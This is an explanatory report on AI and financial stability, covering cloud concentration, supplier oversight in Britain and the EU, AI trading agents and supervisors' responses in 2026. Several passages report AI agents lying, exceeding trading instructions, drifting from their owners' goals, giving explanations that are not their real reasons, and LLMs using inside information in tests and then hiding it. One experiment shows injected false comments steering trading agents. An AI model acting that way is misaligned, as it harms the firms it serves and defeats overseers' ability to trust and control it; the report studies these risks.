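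CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. They made up less than 1% of all Windows computers but included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff often had to repair them one at a time. The ESRB called the outage the largest operational incident in history and cited estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. That is about 0.03% of their annual revenue.

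Some banks and trading firms had trouble that day, but there was no financial crisis. The main exchanges and payment systems kept running. Many of the computers on which banks keep their accounts do not use Windows, and CrowdStrike's competitors had not sent out the same update. Nobody had stolen money or altered records. CrowdStrike also explained within hours that it had caused the problem by mistake, so customers had no reason to think that any bank was insolvent.

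A deliberate attack could remove several of these advantages. The attacker could choose a day when markets were already under stress, hide the cause, damage the backups and strike again during the repairs. The case is therefore less reassuring about attacks than about short accidents. It also shows that a supplier's security product can halt operations at thousands of organisations.

### Whether cloud providers are safer than banks' own systems

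One can object that large cloud providers make banks safer. They spread the fixed costs of security across millions of customers and have data centres in many places, so a fire in one need not stop a bank from operating.

Banks' history of IT failures gives this argument some support. Nine banks and building societies told the Treasury Committee in 2025 that they had suffered at least 158 IT failures in about two years, causing 803 hours of disruption, an average of 89 hours per firm.

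A safer supplier can reduce each bank's risk of an outage and still make a system-wide outage more likely. Suppose a move to the cloud cuts each bank's monthly chance of a serious outage from 1% to 0.1%. If all ten banks choose the same provider, the chance that five or more stop together is also 0.1%. That is about 40,000 times as high as it was with ten independent systems.

How much more likely this is depends on whether a provider's data centres fail independently. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of several British banks. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cited a cloud outage that month as a sign of how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers.

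Banks can reduce this risk by running important services on two clouds at once, so that one can take over if the other fails. This costs more, requires staff who know both systems, and gives attackers more places to look for mistakes. Using two clouds makes sense for payments, but probably not for everything a bank does.

### When defenders share the same AI

If AI helps banks find and fix security flaws, they may come to depend on it. The Bank of England warned that relying on a handful of AI developers for cyber defence could become a new source of concentration risk. The Bank raised this risk in the best of its three scenarios.

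An outage, or a government order like the American one in June, could cut banks off from a model when they need it most. AI developers also rent computing from the large cloud companies, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google. A cloud failure could stop both a bank's systems and the AI it would use to repair them.

Banks that use the same AI model to find software flaws could also all miss the same ones. If ten banks run the same program and their shared model misses 10% of its serious flaws, those flaws stay open at all ten. If half of the banks used a second model that also missed 10%, independently of the first, only 1% of the flaws would escape both, provided the banks shared their findings. The most popular model might be the right choice for a single bank, but the industry would be safer with more variety.

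AI developers could become targets for hackers. To find flaws in a bank's software, a model needs access to the code, and its reports list flaws that the bank has not yet fixed. If a developer stored such reports for many banks, anyone who stole them could learn how to attack all of those banks.

These risks are a reason for banks to keep the ability to switch models and enough skilled staff to manage for a while without one. Giving up AI would be a poor response, because attackers will use it anyway.

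### The Bank's three scenarios and the ESRB's three

The Bank of England and the ESRB each described three ways in which the cyber threat could develop. The Bank's scenarios differ in how well defenders keep up:

- **Defenders stay ahead:** The number of unfixed flaws remains roughly stable, but constant patching causes some outages and takes money from other investment. Attacks on companies outside finance may leave some of them short of cash to repay their loans, but banks' losses stay small.
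- **Shared suppliers fail:** Large firms and major suppliers adapt well, but smaller ones do not. Many firms lose a service at once because attackers break into a common supplier, because the supplier shuts the service down as a precaution, or because everyone struggles to patch and restart connected systems. The trouble can also begin in energy or telecommunications.
- **The backlog rises sharply:** Firms adapt too slowly to attackers' better AI, so known flaws pile up, including in software that much of the industry uses. Attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms, or firms take emergency action with untested patches. Suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time. Disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and people lose confidence because nobody can tell how bad it is.

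The ESRB's scenarios, which also served its case for European access to new models, differ in who attacks and why:

- **Criminals attack weaker firms:** They want money, and they mostly hit small banks, cryptocurrency companies and other non-bank firms. Models of doubtful origin go on sale on illegal markets. One bank fails and some money leaves the EU, but the system keeps working.
- **Spies enter large banks:** Within three months, foreign intelligence services have hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Some banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but dismiss it as noise. Services continue as normal, but the banks gradually lose business.
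- **A state attacks core infrastructure:** A hostile government uses a strong model to get inside payment, clearing and settlement systems, while threat intelligence wrongly points to an attack on energy, water or the defence industry. Fearing that the model will leak, the attackers strike early, spread false information and hand the model to criminals and activists. Backup systems can't cope, and the damage to European finance is severe.

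Neither body assigned probabilities to its scenarios. The ESRB said its own were not forecasts and implied nothing about likelihood, and the Bank called its scenarios "indicative".

All of the ESRB's scenarios begin with a deliberate attack, whereas the Bank's also allow for precautionary shutdowns and accidents like the CrowdStrike outage. The Bank did not, however, include a long spying campaign that harms banks without stopping any service. The Bank's scenarios are alternative outcomes for the whole system, while the ESRB's could all happen at once.

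In the ESRB's scenarios, damage becomes systemic only when a state attacks several core systems at once, whereas in the Bank's middle scenario, trouble at one ordinary supplier could be enough. The Bank's middle scenario also needs the fewest assumptions, because accidents at CrowdStrike and Amazon have already disrupted many firms at once. A crisis would still require a longer outage or a more important supplier. The ESRB's third scenario would do more harm, but much more would have to go wrong, including a government being willing to attack Europe's financial system openly.

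### Britain's critical third parties

Regulators have long been able to tell a bank to manage its suppliers, but a single bank has little influence over Amazon or Microsoft. The FPC began monitoring the risk of relying on a few providers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2023 Parliament passed a law allowing this oversight, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

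The Treasury decides which suppliers are *critical third parties*, usually on the regulators' advice. A supplier qualifies if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, as the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, six days after the Bank's report had stressed the need to put the regime into operation:

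- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Bank of England oversees these companies together with the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The regulators can demand information from the suppliers, assess their resilience and make rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The suppliers must follow six basic rules, according to Out-Law News' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. They must also test how they would cope with severe disruption, assess themselves, and report incidents to the regulators and affected firms. The regulators can use *skilled-person reviews*, in which outside experts examine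 a company, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

The regulators oversee only the services from each company that matter to the financial system. The FCA points out in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that designation differs from the authorisation a bank needs to operate. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

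According to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list on 17 November. Several of these companies are not cloud providers. BlackRock sells Aladdin, a system that many investors use to manage their holdings. Form3 processes payments for banks and says it runs its services on several clouds at once. These additions suggest that the Treasury considers how hard a supplier would be to replace as well as how big it is.

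Nine companies were under oversight in early December 2026. The regulators were still deciding how to recover the cost of overseeing them and had asked for views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The most obvious gap is AI, because the Treasury has named cloud providers but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee had urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, as Morrison Foerster noted. Oversight of Amazon, Google and Microsoft may cover some AI that banks use through their clouds, but it would not give regulators direct power over a developer that withdrew its model or changed how it worked.

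### Supplier oversight in the EU

The EU named its critical suppliers earlier, in November 2025. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, allows the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets to supervise important technology suppliers directly. They designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list also includes the London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data and welcomed the decision, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

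The EU authorities can demand documents, carry out inspections and fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate. But if they find a weakness, they can only recommend a remedy, which the supplier may decline to follow and explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier. This threat is less credible against the suppliers that banks depend on most, because the order could itself cause disruption if the banks had no alternative.

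DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Authorities can combine the registers to see which supplier serves the most firms. The combined registers would show, for example, that 40 banks use three different payment programs, but they might not show that all three rely on the same open-source component or run in the same cloud.

The ESRB pointed out this weakness and added that some financial firms do not have to keep a register. The registers therefore reveal large direct suppliers much better than hidden components. A list of the components inside each program would help, but it would be long and change with every update.

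### The dispute over inspecting suppliers

At the Treasury Committee hearing on 14 July, Bobby Dean asked how far regulators could look inside the suppliers' "black boxes". Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, said that the regime was only just starting and that the PRA would handle supervision. He said he had no concerns about the four companies' willingness to share information because they had been very open in earlier discussions.

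Dean replied that the companies would of course appear cooperative, and asked whether the Bank had the staff and expertise to hold them to account. Benjamin said the PRA had "entire divisions of people who are specialists in operational resilience".

That answer shows that the PRA has relevant experts, but most of their experience is with banks. A cloud provider's systems are far larger, and few people outside the company know them well. The hearing took place one day after the designations took effect, so neither man could cite the results of an inspection. Regulators also rely heavily on suppliers' self-assessments, which skilled-person reviews can only partly check.

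Regulators can, however, test a cloud provider without understanding everything inside it. They can ask it to switch off a data centre and see whether banks' services move to another one within the promised time. They can also ask which parts all the data centres share. Dean's concern applies more strongly to AI used to defend banks, because even a model's developer can't list every kind of flaw the model will miss. A regulator could therefore confirm that the service stays online without learning whether it protects the banks that rely on it.

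## AI that trades, pays and lends

Banks could also let AI make financial decisions, such as buying shares, sending money and approving loans. The Bank of England called the risks of doing so "less immediate" than cyberattacks, and some of them speculative, but thought them worth watching because AI was improving quickly.

### How AI agents differ from older trading programs

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent told to reduce a fund's holdings of chip makers might read the news, choose which shares to sell, place the orders and change its plan when prices move. Most recent trading agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

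Computers have traded for decades, but a traditional program follows fixed rules, such as selling any share that falls 5% below its purchase price. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found that existing regulation relies on three assumptions that LLM agents break:

- **The logic is written down.** An agent can give a reason for a trade, but it may not be the real reason.
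- **The firm's books show everything the program carries over from day to day.** An agent also keeps its own memory, so a false headline stored on Monday can cause a bad trade on Friday.
- **An approved program always responds to the same inputs in the same way.** An agent may not, and its supplier can update the model without the firm noticing.

The senior IMF official Tobias Adrian pointed out in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that high-speed trading firms already use machine learning, in which the computer works out patterns from data. But those systems usually do one narrow job, whereas an agent can decide what to do next.

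### How similar models could sell together

Suppose ten funds own shares in a chip maker that announces a delay. If the funds use ten different models, six might sell £100 million of shares each and four might buy £100 million each, leaving net sales of £200 million. If they all use the same model and get the same answer, to sell £100 million each, net sales are £1 billion. If every £100 million of net sales lowers the price by 0.5%, the price falls by 1% in the first case and 5% in the second. The larger fall might then lead the shared model to sell more.

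Funds that use the same model will not always trade alike, because they have different instructions, data and holdings. Funds that trade with borrowed money are the most dangerous, because they may have to sell again after prices first fall, regardless of their models' output.

People can also herd unintentionally, as any bank run shows, so *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) is wrong to claim that their correlated behaviour is always intentional. The paper is more convincing on competition law, which deters firms from agreeing to act together. Agents with similar training could arrive at the same strategy without any agreement.

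### What trading firms do now

Trading firms mostly use the more autonomous AI systems to do research, help with coding and watch for misconduct. The Bank of England found little evidence of fully autonomous trading. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that agentic trading was "still more talk than actuality".

Firms have good reasons to hesitate, because an agent's behaviour is hard to predict or reliably limit in a changing market. Tests on past data also overstate LLMs' performance, since the models may have learned during training what happened next. In one study that Ren and colleagues reviewed, trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on data from after the models' training period. In another, altering headlines on a single day cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points.

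This could change quickly if agents start to beat older models in fair tests. AI can also make traders act more alike even before it places any orders. If analysts at many funds ask the same model for advice, the people they advise may all sell at the same time.

### Whether AI traders move together in experiments

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven LLMs the same 64 simulated market scenarios, five times each. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The remaining trading activity was correlated, and more strongly in pairs of more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may add less variety than expected.

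Correlation matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, while shared ones do not. If N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. Suppose 100 traders each have a typical error of £10 million. If their errors are independent, the error in their average is typically £1 million. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about £7 million, and adding more traders would barely reduce it. In the experiment, the part that could not cancel out was about half of a single model's variance.

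The link with capability is less certain, because seven models are a small sample and the 21 pairs overlap. The scenarios also included price trends and analysts' opinions, so the better models may have agreed partly because they all responded sensibly to the same information.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. LLM agents traded alongside *noise traders*, which bought and sold at random. The LLM agents moved together toward the true value, and the price stayed closer to that value when more of the traders were LLMs. With only LLMs trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

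The result reversed when every agent received eight comments each round saying that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. The average gap was five to seven times as large with only LLMs trading as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price the right way in only 42% of cases, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

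This is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. But the test was severe, because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, nobody contradicted them, and each market contained only one kind of LLM. Real traders see conflicting reports, and some would profit by buying underpriced shares.

Other experiments give mixed results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with LLMs in place of people. In these studies, each investor has some private information and sees what others have done. Investors herd if, for example, they buy because others have bought, even though their own information points to selling. The LLMs relied more on their private information than people had, which could mean fewer bubbles. But they could also herd when the researchers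 told them to maximise profit, because other investors' trades can contain useful information.

The type of AI also matters. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) described an experiment in which agents that had learned by trial and error tended to pull out too early, while LLMs coped well. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, found that LLMs were very good at settling on the same obvious answer but comparatively poor at choosing different answers when variety would have helped, and a market needs variety when everybody wants to sell.

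Agents might also learn to manipulate prices. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told central bankers in June that algorithms can learn to create bubbles that end in crashes, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). Such algorithms would, in effect, be coordinating on purpose, and could profit both as prices rise and as they fall.

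The Bank of England is working on its own simulation with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will have LLMs manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to find out what makes the LLMs' decisions more or less alike, whether stress increases the similarity, and whether changing the agents' design could reduce it. The project was still under way in June 2026, when the BIS described its aims but gave no results.

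LLM agents have moved together in some experiments, and the harm came mainly from bad information they all shared. None of these experiments shows that agents at different firms have moved together in a real market.

### Breeden's speech in Sintra

A week before the July report, Sarah Breeden set out the Bank's thinking on AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal (Breeden, 2026). She described how AI had moved from producing text and images on request to reasoning, and then to carrying out chains of actions. She expected finance to become faster and more autonomous as a result. The timing would depend on AI's abilities, the supply of computing power, how widely firms adopted AI, and whether investors kept funding it.

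Cyberattacks were her most pressing concern, but she also warned that trading agents might respond to the same triggers in the same way and make a crisis worse, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. Supervisors therefore need to know whether they can observe and contain the combined effects of many firms' agents, as well as whether each firm uses its own models properly.

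She suggested exploring three protections: markets that can withstand agents' behaviour, agents whose goals include the public interest, and a *kill switch* that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI caused a crash. The second seems hard to achieve voluntarily, because a fund whose agent held back from selling in a crash could lose more than its competitors, and its clients might leave.

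A kill switch is more practical, because many exchanges already have *circuit breakers*, which pause trading when prices move too far. But a pause in share trading can lead investors to sell government bonds instead. Adrian added that such safeguards may work less well in markets where buyers and sellers deal privately, and AI could bring fast automated trading to those markets too.

Breeden also doubted that people could approve everything agents do. If a check takes 30 seconds, checking 10,000 transactions takes about 83 hours, or a full working day for ten people. Firms could limit checks to large or unusual transactions, but they would then need to trust the system that selects them.

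She concluded that finance might need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks". In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers interpreted this as a possible shift from the Bank's long-held view that existing rules were enough.

### Payments that have to be certain

Shoppers have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payment themselves. Technology companies, shops and payment firms want to automate that last step, so that a customer could tell an agent to refill the fridge or book a holiday. The Bank is helping to design a new British system for everyday payments that can support this.

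LLMs are *probabilistic*, meaning they may give different answers to the same request. A payment system has to be *deterministic*, meaning the same instruction must always have the same result and everyone must agree on who has paid whom. The Bank of England cited IMF work on this tension. If agents made 10 million payments a day and got 99.9% of them right, 10,000 a day would still go wrong.

A sensible design would let the agent choose the groceries but leave the payment to a conventional program with fixed limits. The program could refuse any payment above £100 or to a shop the customer had not approved. These limits would prevent the largest errors, but the agent could still spend £90 on the wrong groceries. Customers would still need a way to consent to many purchases at once, and the industry would need rules for disputes. Breeden also worried that technology companies might develop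 incompatible systems that shut out competitors.

Most mistakes by shopping agents would be a problem for consumers without threatening financial stability. The danger is greater if a fault shared by many agents causes many wrong payments at once and banks need cash to cover payments that fail or have to be reversed. Agents that managed people's savings could also move deposits out of a troubled bank within minutes.

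Banks might also use AI agents for their own large payments. SUERF's *From prompts to payments* describes experiments in which an agent managed cash in a simulated payment system and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a human. The results are encouraging, but the agent would also have to cope when other banks stopped paying.

### Loan decisions that are hard to explain

Banks have long used statistics to decide who gets a loan. A simple credit score might deduct points for missed payments and add them for a steady income, so a bank can tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. Newer AI helps loan officers read documents and spot patterns. Adrian expected that AI might in time approve and monitor some loans itself, which could help good borrowers whom older methods overlook.

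Supervisors would then have to judge decisions that even the bank might not understand. Reuters reported that Adrian asked how supervisors could assess "agentic loan decisions", which he called "a little bit black box". A model's explanation of its decision may be wrong, so it is not enough to rely on.

A supervisor can test which facts affect a model's decision by changing one at a time. If a model approves an application in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 60 after the supervisor changes the postcode, the postcode affects the decision, whatever explanation the model generates. Adrian did not think supervisors needed to understand every technical detail, as long as they could assess whether the bank controlled its risks.

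Such tests can't show how the loans will perform in a recession, which was Adrian's main concern. Suppose a bank lends £10 million in equal loans, earns 4% after its funding costs and loses half of any loan that defaults. If 2% of borrowers default, it makes £300,000. If 10% default, it loses £100,000. A model trained only on data from good years may not predict which borrowers would default in a bad one. If many banks relied on similar models, they could all discover their models' errors at the same time.

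### The report by the ESRB's scientific advisers

The ESRB's July warning did not cover these uses of AI, but its outside advisers had studied them seven months earlier. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report of the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, starts from five familiar sources of systemic risk: assets that are hard to sell when investors want their money back, exposure to the same losses, links between firms, services without substitutes, and borrowing. For each of eleven features of AI, it then considers which of these sources the feature could create or make worse.

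The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five. Similar models and dependence on a few AI companies could each worsen four. The report also described how trust in AI could suddenly collapse. If AI performs well in good times, people may rely on it for tasks it was never meant to do, then abandon it all at once when they discover a flaw. Everyone who had followed its advice might try to sell the same assets.

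This list of possible dangers is useful, but it doesn't measure them. A feature linked to two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one linked to four, according to the paper. The paper's evidence on adoption was also old. In a spring 2023 survey of 85 EU banks, most were neither using AI nor planning to use it soon, and very few used language models. Investment funds that advertised their use of AI had performed no better or worse than others.

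Cecchetti and colleagues judged that existing tools would probably be sufficient if authorities adjusted them. They proposed that authorities:

- adjust banks' capital and cash requirements for more frequent cyberattacks and faster withdrawals;
- extend circuit breakers, and check whether central banks can lend quickly enough to a wider range of firms;
- review the law on insider trading, because LLMs have used inside information in tests and then hidden it;
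- label financial products that use AI;
- require AI companies to bear some of the losses their products cause, and financial firms to show that they understand the AI they use;
- give supervisors better computing and more experts, shared between EU countries.

Faster central bank lending and better circuit breakers would help in a crash, whatever its cause. Labels would do less for financial stability, because a label on one fund does not show investors how many other funds use the same model. The EU's financial authorities would find it difficult to make AI companies share losses, since those companies are not financial firms and are mostly based outside the EU. The paper also says that AI might change finance so much that authorities would need a new approach.

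### Who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions

At the Treasury Committee's hearing on 14 July, committee member John Grady asked who would be responsible if a bank's AI agent started to cheat and lie. Bailey, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, compared the AI with a human agent. He said the *principal*, the person who gives the instructions, is liable for what the agent does within them, but an agent who goes beyond them is liable instead.

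That works only if the agent is a legal person, meaning it can be sued. An AI is not a legal person, so Bailey thought the bank would normally be liable even when its AI ignored instructions. But he said the courts had hardly tested this, and Grady asked for a written answer.

Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to buy up to £10 million of gilts, and the agent buys £50 million. If the price then falls by 4%, the bank loses £2 million instead of £400,000. In Bailey's view, the bank could not pass the loss to the seller by blaming the AI. It might have a claim against the AI's supplier, depending on their contract.

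European regulators already hold investment firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they buy from others, according to Ren and colleagues, which supports Bailey's answer. Proving what happened may be harder than assigning responsibility, because existing records show what an agent ordered but not why. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

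Responsibility for payments is less clear, because a customer's AI agent may come from a technology company rather than the bank. If the agent buys the wrong holiday, the customer, the bank, the seller and the developer could all blame one another. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should deal with agents.

Making banks liable gives them a strong reason to test agents before using them, but it does not protect the market from agents that follow their instructions. If ten funds tell their agents to limit losses and all ten sell at once, causing a crash, nobody is liable because each agent did what its owner asked.

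## What banks and supervisors were asked to do, and what they did

In 2026 European and British authorities asked financial firms to do a great deal about AI but created almost no new legal duties. Firms already had to manage cyber risk under DORA in the EU and operational resilience rules in Britain. Beyond that, the authorities mostly urged firms to act. The main exception was the ECB, which told the largest euro area banks to write plans and submit them by a fixed date.

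### What the ESRB wanted from other authorities

The ESRB's warning was general and set no deadline. The ESRB wanted supervisors to account for the new risk in their inspections and policies. It also wanted them to check that banks' boards took the risk seriously, had made somebody responsible for it and were spending enough to manage it.

It included the authorities among the possible weak points. If supervisors base their expectations and stress tests on what last year's models could do, banks may pass the tests and still be unprepared.

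The ESRB made a more specific request in 2021, when it recommended that EU authorities build a system for coordinating their response to a large cross-border cyber incident. Recipients must respond to such a recommendation. The authorities built the system, and it now lets financial authorities share information during an incident of this kind. In July 2026 it was harder to know what to ask for. The ESRB wrote that attacks on many institutions at once could cause a lasting rise in risk for which there was "no fully effective mitigation framework available". A general warning makes some sense in that situation, but it left each authority to decide how much to do.

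### The ECB's letter to large banks

The ECB directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to their chief executives. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank to assess the threat at once and submit an action plan by 31 October, with measures, budgets, timetables and the names of those responsible.

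For the short term, she wanted banks to:

- list their technology, including open-source components and software from suppliers, and protect the parts that face the internet first;
- prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches, with enough staff to install them and contracts that oblige suppliers to keep pace;
- watch logs and network traffic more closely for signs of intruders, and strengthen their defences with AI;
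- check whether their budgets, staffing and training were sufficient, and whether their suppliers were ready.

The plans also had to cover slower work. Banks should assume that attackers will sometimes get in, and divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely between parts. They should also replace software that its makers no longer support, and practise recovering from severe attacks.

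Starting with internet-facing systems can get the most exposed flaws fixed much sooner. Suppose a bank has 1,000 unfixed flaws, 100 of them in systems that anyone on the internet can reach, and it can fix 50 a week. It can fix those 100 in two weeks if it starts with them, but if it works in random order, about 50 of them will still be open after ten weeks. Buch also reminded banks that some attacks start inside the network, so they can't put off fixing the other 900 indefinitely.

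The letter reads as a request because Buch wrote that banks "should" submit a plan. The duties behind it come from DORA. But the ECB can order a bank to fix weaknesses or hold more capital, so few chief executives would treat the deadline as optional. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* called the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations".

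Many banks had unresolved findings from earlier inspections and from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, and Buch also told them to deal with the relevant ones without delay. This may turn out to be the most useful demand in the letter, because banks can fix known weaknesses without new analysis, and attackers in the autumn of 2026 mostly exploited old mistakes.

In return, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and was willing to adjust inspections and less urgent repairs case by case. The delay is sensible because the people who answer the questionnaire often also oversee the patching. But it means the ECB won't have its usual comparable data to check the plans against until about three months after it receives them.

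### What is known of the banks' plans

Banks had 116 days to write their plans, and AI improved a good deal in that time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and a plan based on the models of early July might have been out of date when the bank submitted it. Buch also asked for immediate measures, so a bank that only wrote a plan over the summer had not done everything she asked.

Each bank's plan went to the team that supervises it, which will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also promised to compare all the plans, look for common problems and share its conclusions with the banks, but it did not promise to publish them. Outsiders may therefore have only indirect evidence of whether the plans were good.

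Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found weaknesses in cybersecurity and other technology at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The poor scores are more worrying than the 92% figure, since a thorough inspector finds something wrong at almost any large company. But the review appeared less than three weeks after the deadline for the plans, so it probably shows how much the banks had to do rather than whether the plans are working.

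### The British joint statement of May 2026

The British authorities had acted first. On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience, which the FCA carries on its website. It has five headings:

1. *Governance and strategy.* Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set a direction. Spending should reflect the threat, particularly from old systems without support, and firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance.
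2. *Identification and risk management of vulnerabilities.* Firms should be able to sort and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where it helps, while limiting the risk that the repairs themselves cause trouble.
3. *Managing risks from third parties.* Firms should know which outside programs and services they have built into their networks, and be ready to act when suppliers report many flaws at once.
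4. *Protection.* Firms should control who can reach their systems and data, and consider automated defences that react as fast as an AI attacker.
5. *Response and recovery.* Firms should be able to restore services quickly, and should read the advice on cyber resilience that regulators published in October 2025.

The three authorities added that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), agreed that there were no new requirements but saw the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA would interpret the existing ones. For example, if attackers broke into a bank through a program that its supplier no longer supported, the bank would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it to worry about such programs, because the authorities had named them.

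The British statement and the ECB's letter contain much the same requests, and Buch listed the statement among the guidance that euro area banks should consult. The important difference is that British banks did not have to submit a plan. A board facing a deadline has to discuss the subject and commit money to it, but it can note a statement and do nothing more. However, a plan can become a paperwork exercise, and British supervisors can privately question a bank about its preparations at any time.

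### Industry guidance and the planned consultation

British authorities and firms work on such problems together in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). The group held a webinar on frontier AI on 14 May, the day before the joint statement, and issued guidance for firms in June. Buch recommended that guidance to euro area banks, along with advice from Singapore, Canada and Australia. Sharing advice is reasonable because banks everywhere use much of the same software, but a mistake in that advice would spread widely.

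Industry guidance is not binding, but firmer requirements could follow from a consultation that the Bank of England and the PRA were planning on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. The FPC expected the consultation to cover matters relevant to frontier AI, according to the Bank's record of the June meeting. The Financial Stability Board was already consulting on good practice for firms that adopt AI.

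The FPC also raised three questions that it did not answer:

- How resilient should smaller technology suppliers be, as well as the largest?
- How well should a firm be able to recover after attackers have destroyed or altered its systems and data?
- Do firms need shared infrastructure for this?

Shared infrastructure could help small firms most, because they could split the cost of keeping a secure copy of essential records and of the equipment to restore them. But in a widespread attack, all the firms might need it on the same day, and the shared service would also be an attractive target.

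### The European Supervisory Authorities' statement

On 7 July, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets, backed the ESRB's warning. They also promised to work with national authorities on clearer expectations for firms, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. On 31 July, they issued *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which groups their advice under prevention, detection and management. An annex gives examples but creates no additional requirements.

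Much of the annex repeats earlier requests from the ECB and the British authorities, but some of its advice is new. The ESAs advised firms to keep their own source code secret, because AI can search leaked code for flaws. They also wanted firms to check for weaknesses continuously, since an attacker can exploit a flaw that appears the day after an annual test.

The ESAs encouraged firms to automate patches for high-risk systems and, in time, for the backup systems that take over in an emergency. An unpatched backup is open to the same attack as the main system, but if a bank installs a faulty patch on both at once, it may lose both. Patching the backup a few hours later would avoid this but leave it exposed for those hours. The ESAs recognised the danger of a faulty patch and asked for automated testing, fallback plans and a way to reverse each patch.

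The ESAs insisted that firms should adapt the advice to their size and the complexity of their business. Firms must also consider their "interconnectedness", which the ESAs included because many banks can depend on one small firm. Such a firm may not know how many others depend on it, so supervisors would have to tell it.

The ESAs also questioned the critical technology suppliers they oversee about AI threats, and will examine the suppliers' preparations in 2027.

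### Sweden and Norway

Sweden is in the EU but not in the euro area, so the ECB's deadline did not apply to banks based there. Its financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, and its central bank, the Riksbank, belong to the ESRB's General Board. They publicised the warning and called on Swedish firms to prioritise finding and reducing the risks, according to Finansinspektionen's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*. Johan Almenberg, who heads Finansinspektionen, said that companies "need to assume that disruptions will occur". Erik Thedéen, the governor of the Riksbank, stressed that such risks often cross borders.

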